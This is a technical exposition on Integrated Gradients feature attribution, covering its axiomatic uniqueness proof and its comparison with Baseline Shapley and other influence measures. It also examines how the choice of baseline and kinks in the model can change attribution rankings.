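Affine scale invariance means that the units and zero point of a dimension don't affect the attributions. For example, switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must leave every attribution unchanged if we adjust the model to match. Formally, we replace one coordinate xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c ≠ 0, in both the input and the baseline, and the new model undoes this change before applying F.

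Read literally, the five axioms don't single out IG, because a rule that gives zero to every dimension satisfies all of them. The list omits completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi probably took for granted, since they describe it elsewhere in the paper as part of how they frame the attribution problem.

Lundstrom and colleagues found a deeper problem in the proof, which is meant to turn every attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems. The proof first uses affine scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make the inputs non-negative. It then writes F as the difference between two functions that never decrease. For example, if F never falls faster than 2 per unit in any dimension, then F is the difference between F + 2(x₁ + … + xₙ) and 2(x₁ + … + xₙ), and neither of these decreases. By linearity, the attributions for F are the difference between the attributions for these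 two functions, each of which looks like a cost function.

The cost-sharing theorem, however, covers only methods that never charge anyone a negative share, and linearity and affine scale invariance don't guarantee that. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample for models with one dimension, a rule that assigns F(x′) − F(x) to that dimension. The rule satisfies both axioms, but for F(x) = x it assigns −1 when x rises from 0 to 1.

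That rule violates completeness, but adding completeness doesn't repair the proof, as another of their examples shows. The example uses a path that goes once around the edge of the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then follows the diagonal to (1, 1). For other inputs and baselines, the path is stretched to fit. The resulting path method satisfies linearity, dummy, completeness and affine scale invariance. For F = x₁·x₂² it gives −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂, although raising x₁ never lowers the score. This method fails cost-sharing proportionality, so it isn't a second method that satisfies the full list, but it shows that the step from attribution to cost sharing needs another assumption.

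### The repaired theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues added the assumption of non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that also repairs the 2017 claim about path methods. It forbids negative attributions if F never decreases along any path from the baseline to the input on which no dimension reverses direction. This requirement is modest, since no dimension lowers the score in such a case. Economists also included a similar requirement from early on. Mirman and colleagues list a positivity axiom, under which a cost function that grows at least as fast as another must lead to prices at least as high.

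Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) then proved the corrected theorem. IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and cost-sharing proportionality. The theorem covers models that equal their Taylor series near each point, and neural networks built from such functions and functions like max(0, z), wherever IG is defined.

Other methods appear as soon as we drop certain axioms from the list:

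- Without cost-sharing proportionality, Baseline Shapley qualifies.
- Without completeness, twice IG qualifies.
- Without affine scale invariance, we could ignore the model's structure and always divide the change in score in proportion to the displacements. For inputs above the baseline in every dimension, this rule satisfies the other four axioms, but it gives credit to dimensions that the model never uses.

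Dummy and symmetry are no longer on the list because they follow from the other axioms. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, gives an argument for dummy in the pricing setting. Suppose a good that has no effect on the cost is split into two goods that count for one third and two thirds of the original. Neither affects the cost, so by symmetry (which follows from consistency) they have the same price. But consistency and rescaling together require their prices to be in the ratio 1 to 2. Both conditions can hold only if the prices are zero.

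### Why the axioms leave only one method

In the worked example with F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃, dummy, completeness and linearity left open how x₁ and x₂ share the 1 that comes from the product x₁²·x₂. Cost-sharing proportionality and affine scale invariance together determine the split, even though proportionality is an axiom about sums.

Affine scale invariance lets us treat each weighted displacement as a new input with baseline zero. Any method that satisfies it along with completeness and cost-sharing proportionality must therefore agree with the formula for weighted sums. The product x₁²·x₂ isn't a function of a weighted sum, but we can write it as a combination of such functions:

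6·x₁²·x₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂)³ − 8(2x₁ + x₂)³ + 7(3x₁ + x₂)³ − 2(4x₁ + x₂)³

With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the formula fixes x₁'s attribution for each cube, and linearity combines them.

| Cube | Value at (1, 1) | Fraction due to x₁ | Attribution of x₁ | Coefficient × attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 8 | 1/2 | 4 | 12 |
| (2x₁ + x₂)³ | 27 | 2/3 | 18 | −144 |
| (3x₁ + x₂)³ | 64 | 3/4 | 48 | 336 |
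| (4x₁ + x₂)³ | 125 | 4/5 | 100 | −200 |

The last column adds up to 4. Dividing by 6 gives x₁ an attribution of 2/3, which is exactly what IG gives it.

Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums, so the same calculation determines the attributions for every polynomial. Non-decreasing positivity then extends the result to other smooth functions. Suppose F is such a function and P is a polynomial whose slopes are everywhere within ε of those of F. Then F − P + ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) and P − F + ε(x₁ + … + xₙ) are both non-decreasing. For an input above the baseline, their attributions can't be negative, so the attributions for F and P differ by at most ε times the displacement. Letting ε shrink to zero shows that the attributions for F must equal those of IG.

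Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's own proof starts from Friedman and Moulin's result for cost-sharing problems rather than from polynomials. They extend that result to decreasing functions by adding and subtracting a linear function, as Sundararajan and Najmi did. For networks with kinks, they approximate F by smooth functions whose slopes in dimension i approach F's slopes from below, and then from above. Non-decreasing positivity bounds the attribution of dimension i between two sequences that both converge to IG.

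The theorem does not cover cases like max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the straight line runs along a kink and IG is undefined. Cost functions often have such kinks, and Haimanko extended the Aumann–Shapley rule to handle them. In effect, the extension moves slightly off the line in a random direction, takes the slopes there, and averages over directions. Haimanko proved that it is the only rule satisfying the five pricing axioms on non-decreasing piecewise linear cost functions, and on a class of convex ones. For max(x₁, x₂), it gives 1/2 to each dimension.

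### Does the axiom suit machine learning?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems, at first glance, more sensible for cost sharing than for explaining models, and that its suitability depends on the application. Sundararajan and Najmi are also cautious, calling IG's result for the cube "a bit more principled" than Baseline Shapley's.

Hardly any deep network computes a function of the plain sum of its inputs, so proportionality alone constrains very little about how we explain one. Together with the other four axioms, though, it determines the attributions for every model the theorem covers, including models in which adding the inputs would make no sense. Anyone who thinks x₁ and x₂ deserve equal credit for x₁²·x₂, because neither can raise the score from zero without the other, has to reject one of the five axioms. Proportionality is the obvious one to reject, since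 Baseline Shapley satisfies the other four and divides the credit equally.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend IG's answer with a more extreme product, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, with both displacements equal to 2. Baseline Shapley still gives each dimension half the credit, a split they call naive, while IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁. Their argument appeals to a different intuition, that a variable deserves credit for each time it appears as a factor, and it won't persuade someone who cares what each variable could have done alone.

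The axiom is most convincing when the dimensions are amounts of the same thing, like word counts or the readings of several power meters. How finely such a total is divided is often an arbitrary result of how records were kept, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on that. The axiom is harder to justify when the dimensions are different kinds of quantity, like a temperature and an airflow. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist, and they suggest using the more distinctive axioms to identify the contexts in which IG is preferable.

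### Attributions proportional to a linear model's weights

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues use "proportionality" in yet another sense in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). For a linear model F = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + b, they require the attributions to be proportional to the weights θᵢ, with the same multiplier for every dimension. They regard this as a sanity check for explanation methods and prove that two methods pass it: SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random points near the input, and C-LIME, which fits a linear model to F's scores at such points.

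IG fails this check in general. For a linear model, the attribution to dimension i is θᵢ times that dimension's displacement, so the attributions are proportional to the weights only if all dimensions with nonzero weights have the same displacement. Dividing each attribution by its displacement gives the average gradient, which for a linear model is the weight.

This check conflicts with affine scale invariance, so failing it isn't necessarily a fault. Weights depend on the units of each dimension, so attributions proportional to the weights change with the units, but affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same. Unless all its attributions are zero, a method can't satisfy both conditions for a linear model that uses two or more dimensions.

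## When rankings by Integrated Gradients agree with other measures of influence

In the worked example, IG ranks the dimensions in the order x₁, x₃, x₂. Influence has at least four reasonable definitions that don't involve IG, and for this model each gives a different order from IG and from the other three.

### Four other measures of influence

The removal effect of a dimension is the fall in F when we set that dimension to its baseline value and leave the others at their input values. The solo effect is the rise in F when we set the dimension to its input value and leave the others at the baseline. The other two measures are the gradient at the input and Baseline Shapley, which averages the change in F from switching the dimension from its baseline value to its input value, over all orders of switching the dimensions.

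In F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), setting either x₁ or x₂ to 0 reduces the product from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1. Neither raises the score on its own, so each has a solo effect of 0.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | x₁, x₃, x₂ |
| Removal effect | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | x₁ and x₂ tied, then x₃ |
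| Solo effect | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | x₃, then x₁ and x₂ tied |
| Gradient at the input | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | x₁, x₂, x₃ |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | three-way tie |

Each measure suits a different practical question. For a detector whose score rises as a machine's readings become more abnormal, with a normal observation as the baseline, the removal effect shows whether repairing one fault would bring the score down. The solo effect shows whether one reading could have set off the alarm without the others. The gradient shows which reading would move the score most if it changed slightly. Baseline Shapley is suited to dividing the increase in score among the readings when there is no reason to think that one changed before another. IG also divides the increase, but it treats all the readings as moving together, at a steady pace, from their normal values to their present ones. That may describe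 slow wear fairly well, but not a valve that suddenly sticks.

The gradient and IG belong to the same family. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define influence as the partial derivative averaged over a distribution of inputs. If the distribution is a single point, the result is the gradient. If it is uniform on the segment from baseline to input, the result is similar to IG but leaves out the displacement, which is 1 for every dimension here. They proved that averages of this kind are the only measures that satisfy a set of natural axioms. But the analyst still has to choose the distribution, and in the worked example x₂ ranks second or last depending on that choice.

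### Why the orders differ

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, explain the differences between measures like these by how much interaction each one counts. They split the change in score into the effect of each dimension by itself and, for every group of dimensions, an extra effect that appears only when the whole group has moved. In the worked example, x₃ has an effect of 1/2 by itself, while x₁ and x₂ have no effect by themselves but have a joint effect of 1.

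The solo effect leaves out joint effects. The removal effect counts each joint effect in full for every member of the group, which is why the removal effects add up to 2.5 although the score rose by only 1.5. Baseline Shapley divides each joint effect equally among the members. (Fumagalli and colleagues call these pure, full and partial effects.) IG also divides each joint effect among the members, but not always equally.

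Interaction matters most for the ranking of dimensions with similar influence. Suppose we replace the 0.5 in front of x₃ with a positive number c. Then x₃ ranks first by solo effect for every c, by Baseline Shapley for c above 1/2, by IG for c above 2/3, by removal effect for c above 1, and by the gradient for c above 2. The top dimension therefore depends on the measure when c is below 2, but all five measures put x₃ first when c is above 2.

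In a trained model, even the sign of an effect can depend on the measure. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". It scored about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. Adding "but" to the baseline lowered the score (a negative solo effect), and removing it from the full sentence also lowered the score (a positive removal effect). The word interacts strongly and positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable", presumably because "bad, but" suggests that praise is coming.

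If all the interactions have the same sign, the IG and Baseline Shapley attributions lie between the solo and removal effects. Suppose, for example, that every displacement is positive and that raising one dimension never reduces the partial derivative with respect to another. The partial derivative for xᵢ is then lowest when all the other dimensions are at the baseline and highest when they are all at the input. The solo effect adds up the lowest values and the removal effect adds up the highest, so both attributions lie between them. For x₁ in the worked example, the limits are 0 and 1, with IG at 2/3 and Baseline Shapley at 1/2. If the solo effect of one dimension exceeds the removal effect of another, their ranges don't overlap, and all four measures rank the pair the same way.

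### How Integrated Gradients divides a product

The 2/3 and 1/3 that IG gives to x₁ and x₂ follow from the rule that it divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. To derive the rule for a zero baseline, let

F = x₁^m₁ × … × xₙ^mₙ

and let M be the sum of the exponents. Along the line, every coordinate is a times its input value, so the score at fraction a is a^M × F(x). For a power, multiplying the partial derivative by the variable brings down the exponent, so xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ = mᵢ × F at every point. On the line the variable is a·xᵢ, and dividing by a gives

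xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ(ax) = mᵢ × a^(M−1) × F(x)

The average of a^(M−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/M, hence

IGᵢ = (mᵢ / M) × F(x)

For x₁²·x₂, IG attributes 2/3 of the product to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents, 2 and 1. The input values change the product but not these shares, which are the same at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that this rule nearly defines IG. A smooth F that equals its Taylor series is a limit of sums of such products. If a method splits the value of each product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, and its attributions for longer and longer Taylor approximations of F converge to its attributions for F, the method must be IG.

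With a nonzero baseline, the rule applies to powers of the displacements, and we have to expand F first. Take x₁·x₂² with baseline (1, 1) and input (2, 2), so that the score rises from 1 to 8. In terms of the displacements d₁ and d₂, the rise is

d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₁d₂ + d₂² + d₁d₂²

and both displacements are 1. IG gives x₁ the first term, half of the third and a third of the last, which comes to 7/3. The remaining 14/3 goes to x₂. Baseline Shapley divides both joint terms equally and gives 5/2 and 9/2. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derive general formulas for this function that yield the same numbers. With a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley would have tied the two dimensions, because x₂ then has no effect by itself.

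Feng and colleagues also proved that IG and Baseline Shapley agree exactly on a plain product x₁·x₂·…·xₙ, whatever the baseline. Every displacement in a term of the expanded product has exponent 1, so under the exponent rule IG divides the term equally among its dimensions, as Baseline Shapley does. The two methods also agree on sums of plain products, even with added functions of single dimensions. For polynomials, they can therefore differ only if some joint term contains a repeated factor. The removal and solo effects still differ from both methods on a plain product.

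### The minimum of two inputs

Networks built from functions like max(0, z) have kinks instead of repeated factors. A simple interaction in such a network is the minimum of two inputs, since min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁). We can compare two inputs, (0.9, 1) and (1.1, 1), using the baseline (0, 0).

IG attributes the whole increase in the output to the smaller coordinate, as it did for the earlier input (1, 3). The smaller coordinate is x₁ at (0.9, 1) and x₂ at (1.1, 1).

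| Measure | x₁ and x₂ at (0.9, 1) | x₁ and x₂ at (1.1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Removal effect | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1 and 1 |
| Solo effect | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

From the first input to the second, x₁ and the score rose, while x₂ and the model stayed the same. Yet IG's attribution for x₁ fell from 0.9 to 0, and the ranking reversed. By removal effect, the two dimensions are tied at both inputs, because setting either one to its baseline drops the score to zero.

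This violates demand monotonicity, an axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi took from cost sharing. If F never decreases as xᵢ rises, then raising xᵢ with everything else fixed must not lower its attribution. The removal effect, the solo effect and Baseline Shapley all satisfy the axiom because each is a difference, or an average of differences, between F with xᵢ at its input value and F with xᵢ at its baseline value. Raising xᵢ never lowers the first term and doesn't change the second. IG violates the axiom because changing the input also tilts the line along which IG measures the slopes, and here the new line runs on the other side of the kink.

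The failure persists when the kink is smoothed. If we replace max(0, z) with the nearly identical smooth curve ln(1 + e^(100z))/100, IG's attribution for x₁ falls from about 0.84 to about 0.08 as x₁ rises from 0.9 to 1.1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove more generally that, as such a smoothed network approaches the original one, IG's attributions converge to those of the original, provided that the line doesn't run along a kink.

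A small change to IG could not avoid the problem, because Friedman and Moulin showed that no cost-sharing method that is additive and satisfies dummy can have both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing, the condition that became cost-sharing proportionality. One therefore has to choose between dividing a plain sum in proportion to the inputs, as IG does, and guaranteeing that increasing an input never lowers its attribution.

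IG's attribution is defensible if the aim is to find the bottleneck, since at (0.9, 1) only an increase in x₁ would raise the score. It is a poor guide for an analyst who tracks one sensor's attribution from day to day. The attribution falls from 0.9 to 0 as the sensor's reading moves further from its normal value, so the analyst could mistake the change for a return to normal.

Sundararajan and Najmi also use the minimum, at (5, 1), to illustrate how the two methods differ, but they print the wrong values for Baseline Shapley, 2.5 for x₁ and −1.5 for x₂. Under their own definition, a dimension stays at its baseline value of 0 until it is switched to its input value. The minimum therefore stays at 0 until the second dimension is switched, which raises it to 1. Each dimension is second in one of the two orders, so each gets an average of 0.5. Neither value can be negative, because raising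 an input never lowers the minimum. The mistake probably arose from leaving an absent input out of the minimum altogether, which makes the minimum 5 when only x₁ is present and gives the printed numbers. These still add up to 1, so a check of completeness wouldn't have caught the mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi's interpretation, that x₁ tries to increase the minimum and x₂ tries to decrease it, depends on the wrong numbers.

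### Sums of one-dimensional functions

The simplest case in which the measures agree is a model without interactions,

F = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

When F is a sum of functions of single dimensions, F(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), moving dimension i from its baseline value x′ᵢ to its input value xᵢ changes F by fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever values the other dimensions have. This difference is therefore the solo effect, the removal effect and the change recorded when dimensions are switched one at a time in any order. It is also the IG attribution, because the choice of path makes no difference when dimensions don't interact. All four measures give the same values, and so the same ranking.

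The gradient can still disagree, because curvature affects it even when the inputs don't interact. For F = 1.2x₁ + x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the other four measures give 1.2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, but the gradient is 1.2 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

Conversely, if the solo and removal effects are equal for every baseline and input, F must be a sum of this kind. When the baseline and input differ in only two dimensions, the difference between the removal effect and the solo effect is the joint effect of those two dimensions, so if the two effects are always equal, there can't be any interaction.

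### Increasing functions of a weighted sum

Let F = G(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where G is strictly increasing. Let cᵢ be the weighted displacement wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), s′ the weighted sum at the baseline, and s the weighted sum at the input. IG's attributions are cᵢ times a common positive factor, so they follow the order of the cᵢ. The solo effect, G(s′ + cᵢ) − G(s′), and the removal effect, G(s) − G(s − cᵢ), both increase with cᵢ, so they give the same order. Every comparison that enters into Baseline Shapley also gives this order, because replacing a dimension with a smaller cᵢ by one with a larger cᵢ always raises the weighted sum.

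The logistic regression from the discussion of the cost-sharing axiom has weighted displacements of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, and its weighted sum rises from 0 to 3.

| Measure | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.302 | 0.226 | −0.075 |
| Removal effect | 0.222 | 0.135 | −0.018 |
| Solo effect | 0.381 | 0.318 | −0.122 |
| Gradient × displacement | 0.090 | 0.068 | −0.023 |
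| Baseline Shapley | 0.300 | 0.225 | −0.072 |

Every row gives the same order, although the first dimension's solo effect is more than four times the product of its gradient and displacement. The gradient must be multiplied by the displacement here, because the gradient alone would order the dimensions by their weights. The slope of G at the input must also be positive, or the dimensions tie under the gradient measure.

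When F is an increasing function of a sum of one-dimensional functions, the removal effect, the solo effect and Baseline Shapley still agree on the order, by the same argument, but IG can disagree with all three. Consider F = (0.9x₁² + x₂)² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Inside the bracket, x₁ contributes 0.9 and x₂ contributes 1, so x₂ ranks first by removal effect (2.80 against 2.61), by solo effect (1 against 0.81) and by Baseline Shapley. IG puts x₁ first, with 2.01 against 1.60. Because x₁ is squared inside the bracket, most of its contribution comes late on the line from baseline to input, where the outer square is steepest, and IG attributes the extra rise to x₁. So if an analyst squares a reading or takes its logarithm before feeding it to a logistic regression, the IG ranking can depend on whether IG is applied to the raw reading or the transformed one.

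### When one dimension dominates another

The third condition concerns one pair of dimensions at a time. Consider the box between baseline and input, that is, all the points whose every coordinate lies between its baseline value and its input value. Let dᵤ and dᵥ be the displacements of two dimensions u and v, and suppose that everywhere in the box

dᵤ × ∂F/∂xᵤ ≥ dᵥ × ∂F/∂xᵥ

Then all the measures rank u at least as high as v, if we multiply the gradient by the displacement. For the gradient, this is the inequality at the input, and for IG, it follows from averaging the inequality along the line.

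For the other measures, we compare corners of the box. Choose any set S of the remaining dimensions and put those in S at their input values and the rest at the baseline. Start at the corner where v is at its input value and u is at the baseline, and move in a straight line to the corner where u is at its input value and v is at the baseline. The path stays inside the box. Dimension u moves forward by dᵤ while v moves back by dᵥ, so the slope of F along the path is

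dᵤ × ∂F/∂xᵤ − dᵥ × ∂F/∂xᵥ

which is never negative. The score with S and u switched on is therefore at least the score with S and v switched on.

If S is empty, this means that u's solo effect is at least v's. If S contains all the remaining dimensions, it means that the score without v is at least the score without u, so removing u lowers the score at least as much as removing v.

For Baseline Shapley, pair each order of switching with the order in which u and v trade places, and compare u's change in the first order with v's change in the second. Let S be the dimensions other than v that are switched on before u in the first order. If u comes before v in that order, both changes start from S, and u's change is at least as large by the corner comparison. If u comes after v, u's change starts from S and v, while v's change starts from S and u. Both changes end at the same score, and u's starts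 from a score that is no higher, so u's change is again at least as large. Averaging over all the pairs shows that u's attribution is at least v's.

An increasing function of a weighted sum meets the condition for every pair of inputs, because each side of the inequality is a weighted displacement times the same slope. If x₃ has coefficient c in the worked example, the condition holds for x₃ against x₁ once c reaches 2, because the partial derivative 2x₁x₂ never exceeds 2 in the box. The last of the five measures, the gradient, also stops ranking x₁ above x₃ at c = 2.

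The condition is sufficient but not necessary. F = 1.2x₁ + x₂² violates it because x₂'s partial derivative exceeds 1.2 once x₂ passes 0.6, but the four measures other than the gradient still agree.

### Symmetric monotonicity

The condition is closely related to an axiom from economics. In *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, Young (1985) was concerned that a firm's method of sharing common costs could encourage product managers to distort production. He argued that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of output, the method should charge that product a lower unit cost. He proved, without assuming additivity, that Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only symmetric method that satisfies this principle.

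Lundstrom and Razaviyayn adapted the idea to models under the name symmetric monotonicity. If the partial derivative for one dimension is at least as large as that for another everywhere in the box, then the first dimension's attribution per unit of displacement must be at least as large as the second's. The two dimensions may belong to the same model or to different ones. A dimension with no displacement must get zero attribution. For models that equal their Taylor series, IG is the only method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, dummy and linearity. When we rescale the dimensions of a single model so that all displacements are 1, the axiom gives the IG part of the dominance condition.

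Baseline Shapley passes the dominance condition but fails the axiom, because the axiom compares attributions per unit. The two partial derivatives of (x₁ + x₂)³ are equal everywhere, so the axiom requires equal attributions per unit. At (5, 1), IG attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, which is 36 per unit for both. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, which is 34 per unit for x₁ and 46 for x₂.

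IG's attribution per unit never falls when a change to the model makes the model steeper in xᵢ throughout the box. But the attribution per unit is not monotonic in xᵢ itself, and can fall to zero as xᵢ increases in a fixed model.

### What to expect from a trained network

A trained network is rarely an exact sum of one-dimensional functions, even if the process that generated its data is. Feng and colleagues fitted networks to 10,000 simulated observations of a sum of five one-dimensional functions, plus noise. IG and Baseline Shapley are identical for the true function, but they differed for the fitted network at the 100 random points the researchers checked, because the network had picked up interactions that the true function doesn't have. The researchers judged the differences "not substantial". In a second simulation, the true function contained interactions such as 0.5·x₃·x₄² and 2·max(x₅,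 x₆), on which the two methods already differ, and fitting a network didn't make the differences much larger. The researchers concluded that the choice between the methods is mostly a matter of convenience. They preferred Baseline Shapley because it also works for models based on decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

This is mildly reassuring about amounts but weaker evidence about rankings, since a small difference in amounts can reorder two nearly equal dimensions. It also applies only to Baseline Shapley, and the removal and solo effects can differ from IG much more.

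Models trained on real data often learn strong interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a tree-based model on California house prices and measured how much each dimension contributed to the variance of its predictions. Median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong one when they included its interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude. Income would have ranked near the bottom by solo effect but much higher by removal effect.

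The weighted-sum condition is even more restrictive. Logistic regression meets it, but a network with hidden layers generally doesn't. Its last layer may compute an increasing function of a weighted sum, but that sum is over hidden units, which are themselves nonlinear functions of the inputs.

Dominance is the most useful of the three conditions for networks, because it can hold for some pairs even if it fails for others. It is most plausible when the displacements are very unequal. If a detector's supply temperature is far from normal and its fan speed is almost normal, the displacement factor is large on the temperature side of the inequality and tiny on the fan side. The condition then holds unless the score is nearly flat in temperature, or slopes the wrong way, somewhere in the box. The condition will almost never hold for two neighbouring pixels in a photograph, because their displacements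 are similar and an image classifier's partial derivatives vary so much that one pixel's side of the inequality is unlikely to stay larger over the whole box.

The box also includes corners that mix input values with baseline values, and these may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sampling points from the box can only disprove dominance. Interval arithmetic can prove it by computing guaranteed limits for the partial derivatives over a whole region, but for deep networks these limits are often too loose to be useful.

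With few dimensions, it is easier to compute the other measures directly. For 12 readings, computing every removal and solo effect takes 26 evaluations of F, one at the input, one at the baseline and two for each reading. Exact Baseline Shapley values take 2¹² = 4,096 evaluations, one for each corner of the box. If IG, the removal effect and the solo effect all rank the temperature above the fan speed, the engineer can keep that order without deciding which of them defines influence correctly. If they disagree, the engineer has to decide whether the question is about repairing one fault, one fault acting alone, or dividing the whole change in the score.

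## How the baseline and numerical error change the ranking

The comparisons so far used a given baseline and exact integrals. In practice, an analyst has to choose the baseline, and a computer estimates each integral from a limited number of points. The choice of baseline and the estimation error can each change the ranking of the dimensions.

### One input, several orders

For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives 3 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. With the baseline (0.5, 0), it gives them 1.5 and 2, so x₂ ranks first, although the model and the input are the same. In a linear model the baseline affects only the displacement from baseline to input, but in a nonlinear model it can also change the integral of the gradients along the line between them. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls this second factor in the IG formula the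 "cumulated gradients".

The effect is strongest for a dimension that equals its baseline value, because its attribution is always zero. In the worked example F = x₁²·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ with input (1, 1, 1), replacing the baseline (0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 0) keeps the baseline score at 0, but x₁ no longer changes between the baseline and the input. The attributions become 0, 1 and 1/2, and x₁ drops from first place to last.

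Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird photograph explained with a black image as the baseline. The bird's black pixels all get zero attribution because they match the baseline, even if the network uses them to recognise the bird. A white baseline gives white pixels zero attribution instead. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image, which fewer pixels match exactly.

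It isn't obvious that one of these orders must be right. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) argue that IG answers different questions with different baselines, but that baselines meant to represent "nothing there" should give consistent explanations. They tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They split IG into the contributions of individual routes through the network, then ranked the 16,384 routes from one hidden neuron to the digit-3 output by the absolute size of their contributions. Generally, more than 80% of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 routes under a black baseline were also in the corresponding lists under grey, white and average-image baselines.

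This agreement may not extend to pixels. The digits are bright strokes on a black background, so a black baseline gives zero attribution to the background, and a white baseline gives zero to the fully white pixels. The brightest pixels of a stroke can therefore rank highest with the black baseline and tie at zero with the white one, even if the ranking of routes inside the network stays the same.

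### The nearest normal observation

For anomaly detection, Sipple and Youssef propose a procedure that picks a different baseline for each anomaly:

1. Score the normalised training data and keep the observations that score above 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
2. Cluster these observations by Euclidean distance. They recommend DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance.
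3. Pick up to n observations at random from each cluster.
4. For each anomaly, use the nearest of these observations as the baseline.

Clustering matters because machines have several normal modes, such as heating and cooling, and a plain random sample would come mostly from the most common one. Sipple and Youssef plotted three readings from 36 ventilation units and found that the clustered sample covered the normal regions much better than a plain random sample more than twice its size. They justify the last step by Occam's razor, because the nearest normal observation gives the simplest explanation of what is wrong.

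An example from Sipple and Youssef shows how much the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. An anomaly is equally far from two normal points, b and c, which belong to different normal modes. The detector scores the anomaly 0 and both normal points 1. The attributions are [0, 1] with b as the baseline and [1, 0] with c, and Sipple and Youssef accept both as valid.

A small change in the anomaly's position can reverse the ranking, which is worse than a tie. For example, with F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, an anomaly at (0, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (1, 0) have the scores they describe. If the anomaly is at (0.01, 0) instead, c is the nearer baseline and x₁ gets the whole attribution of 0.99. At (0, 0.01), b is nearer and x₂ gets all of it. The jump comes from switching baselines, since F is smooth and the attributions against either baseline alone would barely change.

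The distance measure can also change the ranking. Sipple and Youssef allow either Euclidean distance or city-block distance, which adds up the displacements along each dimension. From an anomaly at (0, 0), the point (0.7, 0.7) is nearer than (0, 1.2) by Euclidean distance (0.99 against 1.2) but farther by city-block distance (1.4 against 1.2). Euclidean distance therefore selects (0.7, 0.7) as the baseline, which lets both dimensions receive credit, while city-block distance selects (0, 1.2), which gives x₁ none.

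### Do nearby baselines give nearby attributions?

Sipple and Youssef state a theorem suggesting that, within a single mode, it should make little difference which observation the procedure picks as the baseline. If two baselines c₁ and c₂ are equally far from the anomaly and have the same score, the difference between their attributions tends to zero in every dimension as c₁ and c₂ approach each other.

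The theorem is false for models with kinks. Lundstrom and colleagues studied whether IG is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that moving a point by a distance d changes an attribution by at most some constant times d. They held the baseline at (0, 0) and moved the input across the kink of F = |x₁ − x₂|, from just above the diagonal near (1, 1) to just below it. The attribution of x₁ jumped from −1 to 1, however small the move. Swapping the input and the baseline only reverses the signs of the attributions, so moving the baseline can cause a jump of the same size.

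Their two points aren't quite equally far from the origin, so the example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The function F = min(x₁, x₂) meets all of them with the anomaly at (0, 0) and the baselines at (1, 1 + δ) and (1 + δ, 1), for some small positive δ. F is 0 at the anomaly and 1 at both baselines, which are equally far from the anomaly. IG attributes the whole rise in F to the baseline's smaller coordinate, so the attributions are (1, 0) for the first baseline and (0, 1) for the second. The two rankings stay opposite even as δ shrinks and the baselines converge.

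Sipple and Youssef's proof wrongly splits the integral of one partial derivative from the anomaly to c₁ into an integral from the anomaly to c₂ plus one from c₂ to c₁. This works for a function of one variable, but here the three integrals run along the sides of a triangle, and a single partial derivative can take quite different values on the two long sides. Their assumption that the gradient is bounded doesn't prevent this, since the partial derivatives of the minimum never exceed 1 but can still differ between those sides.

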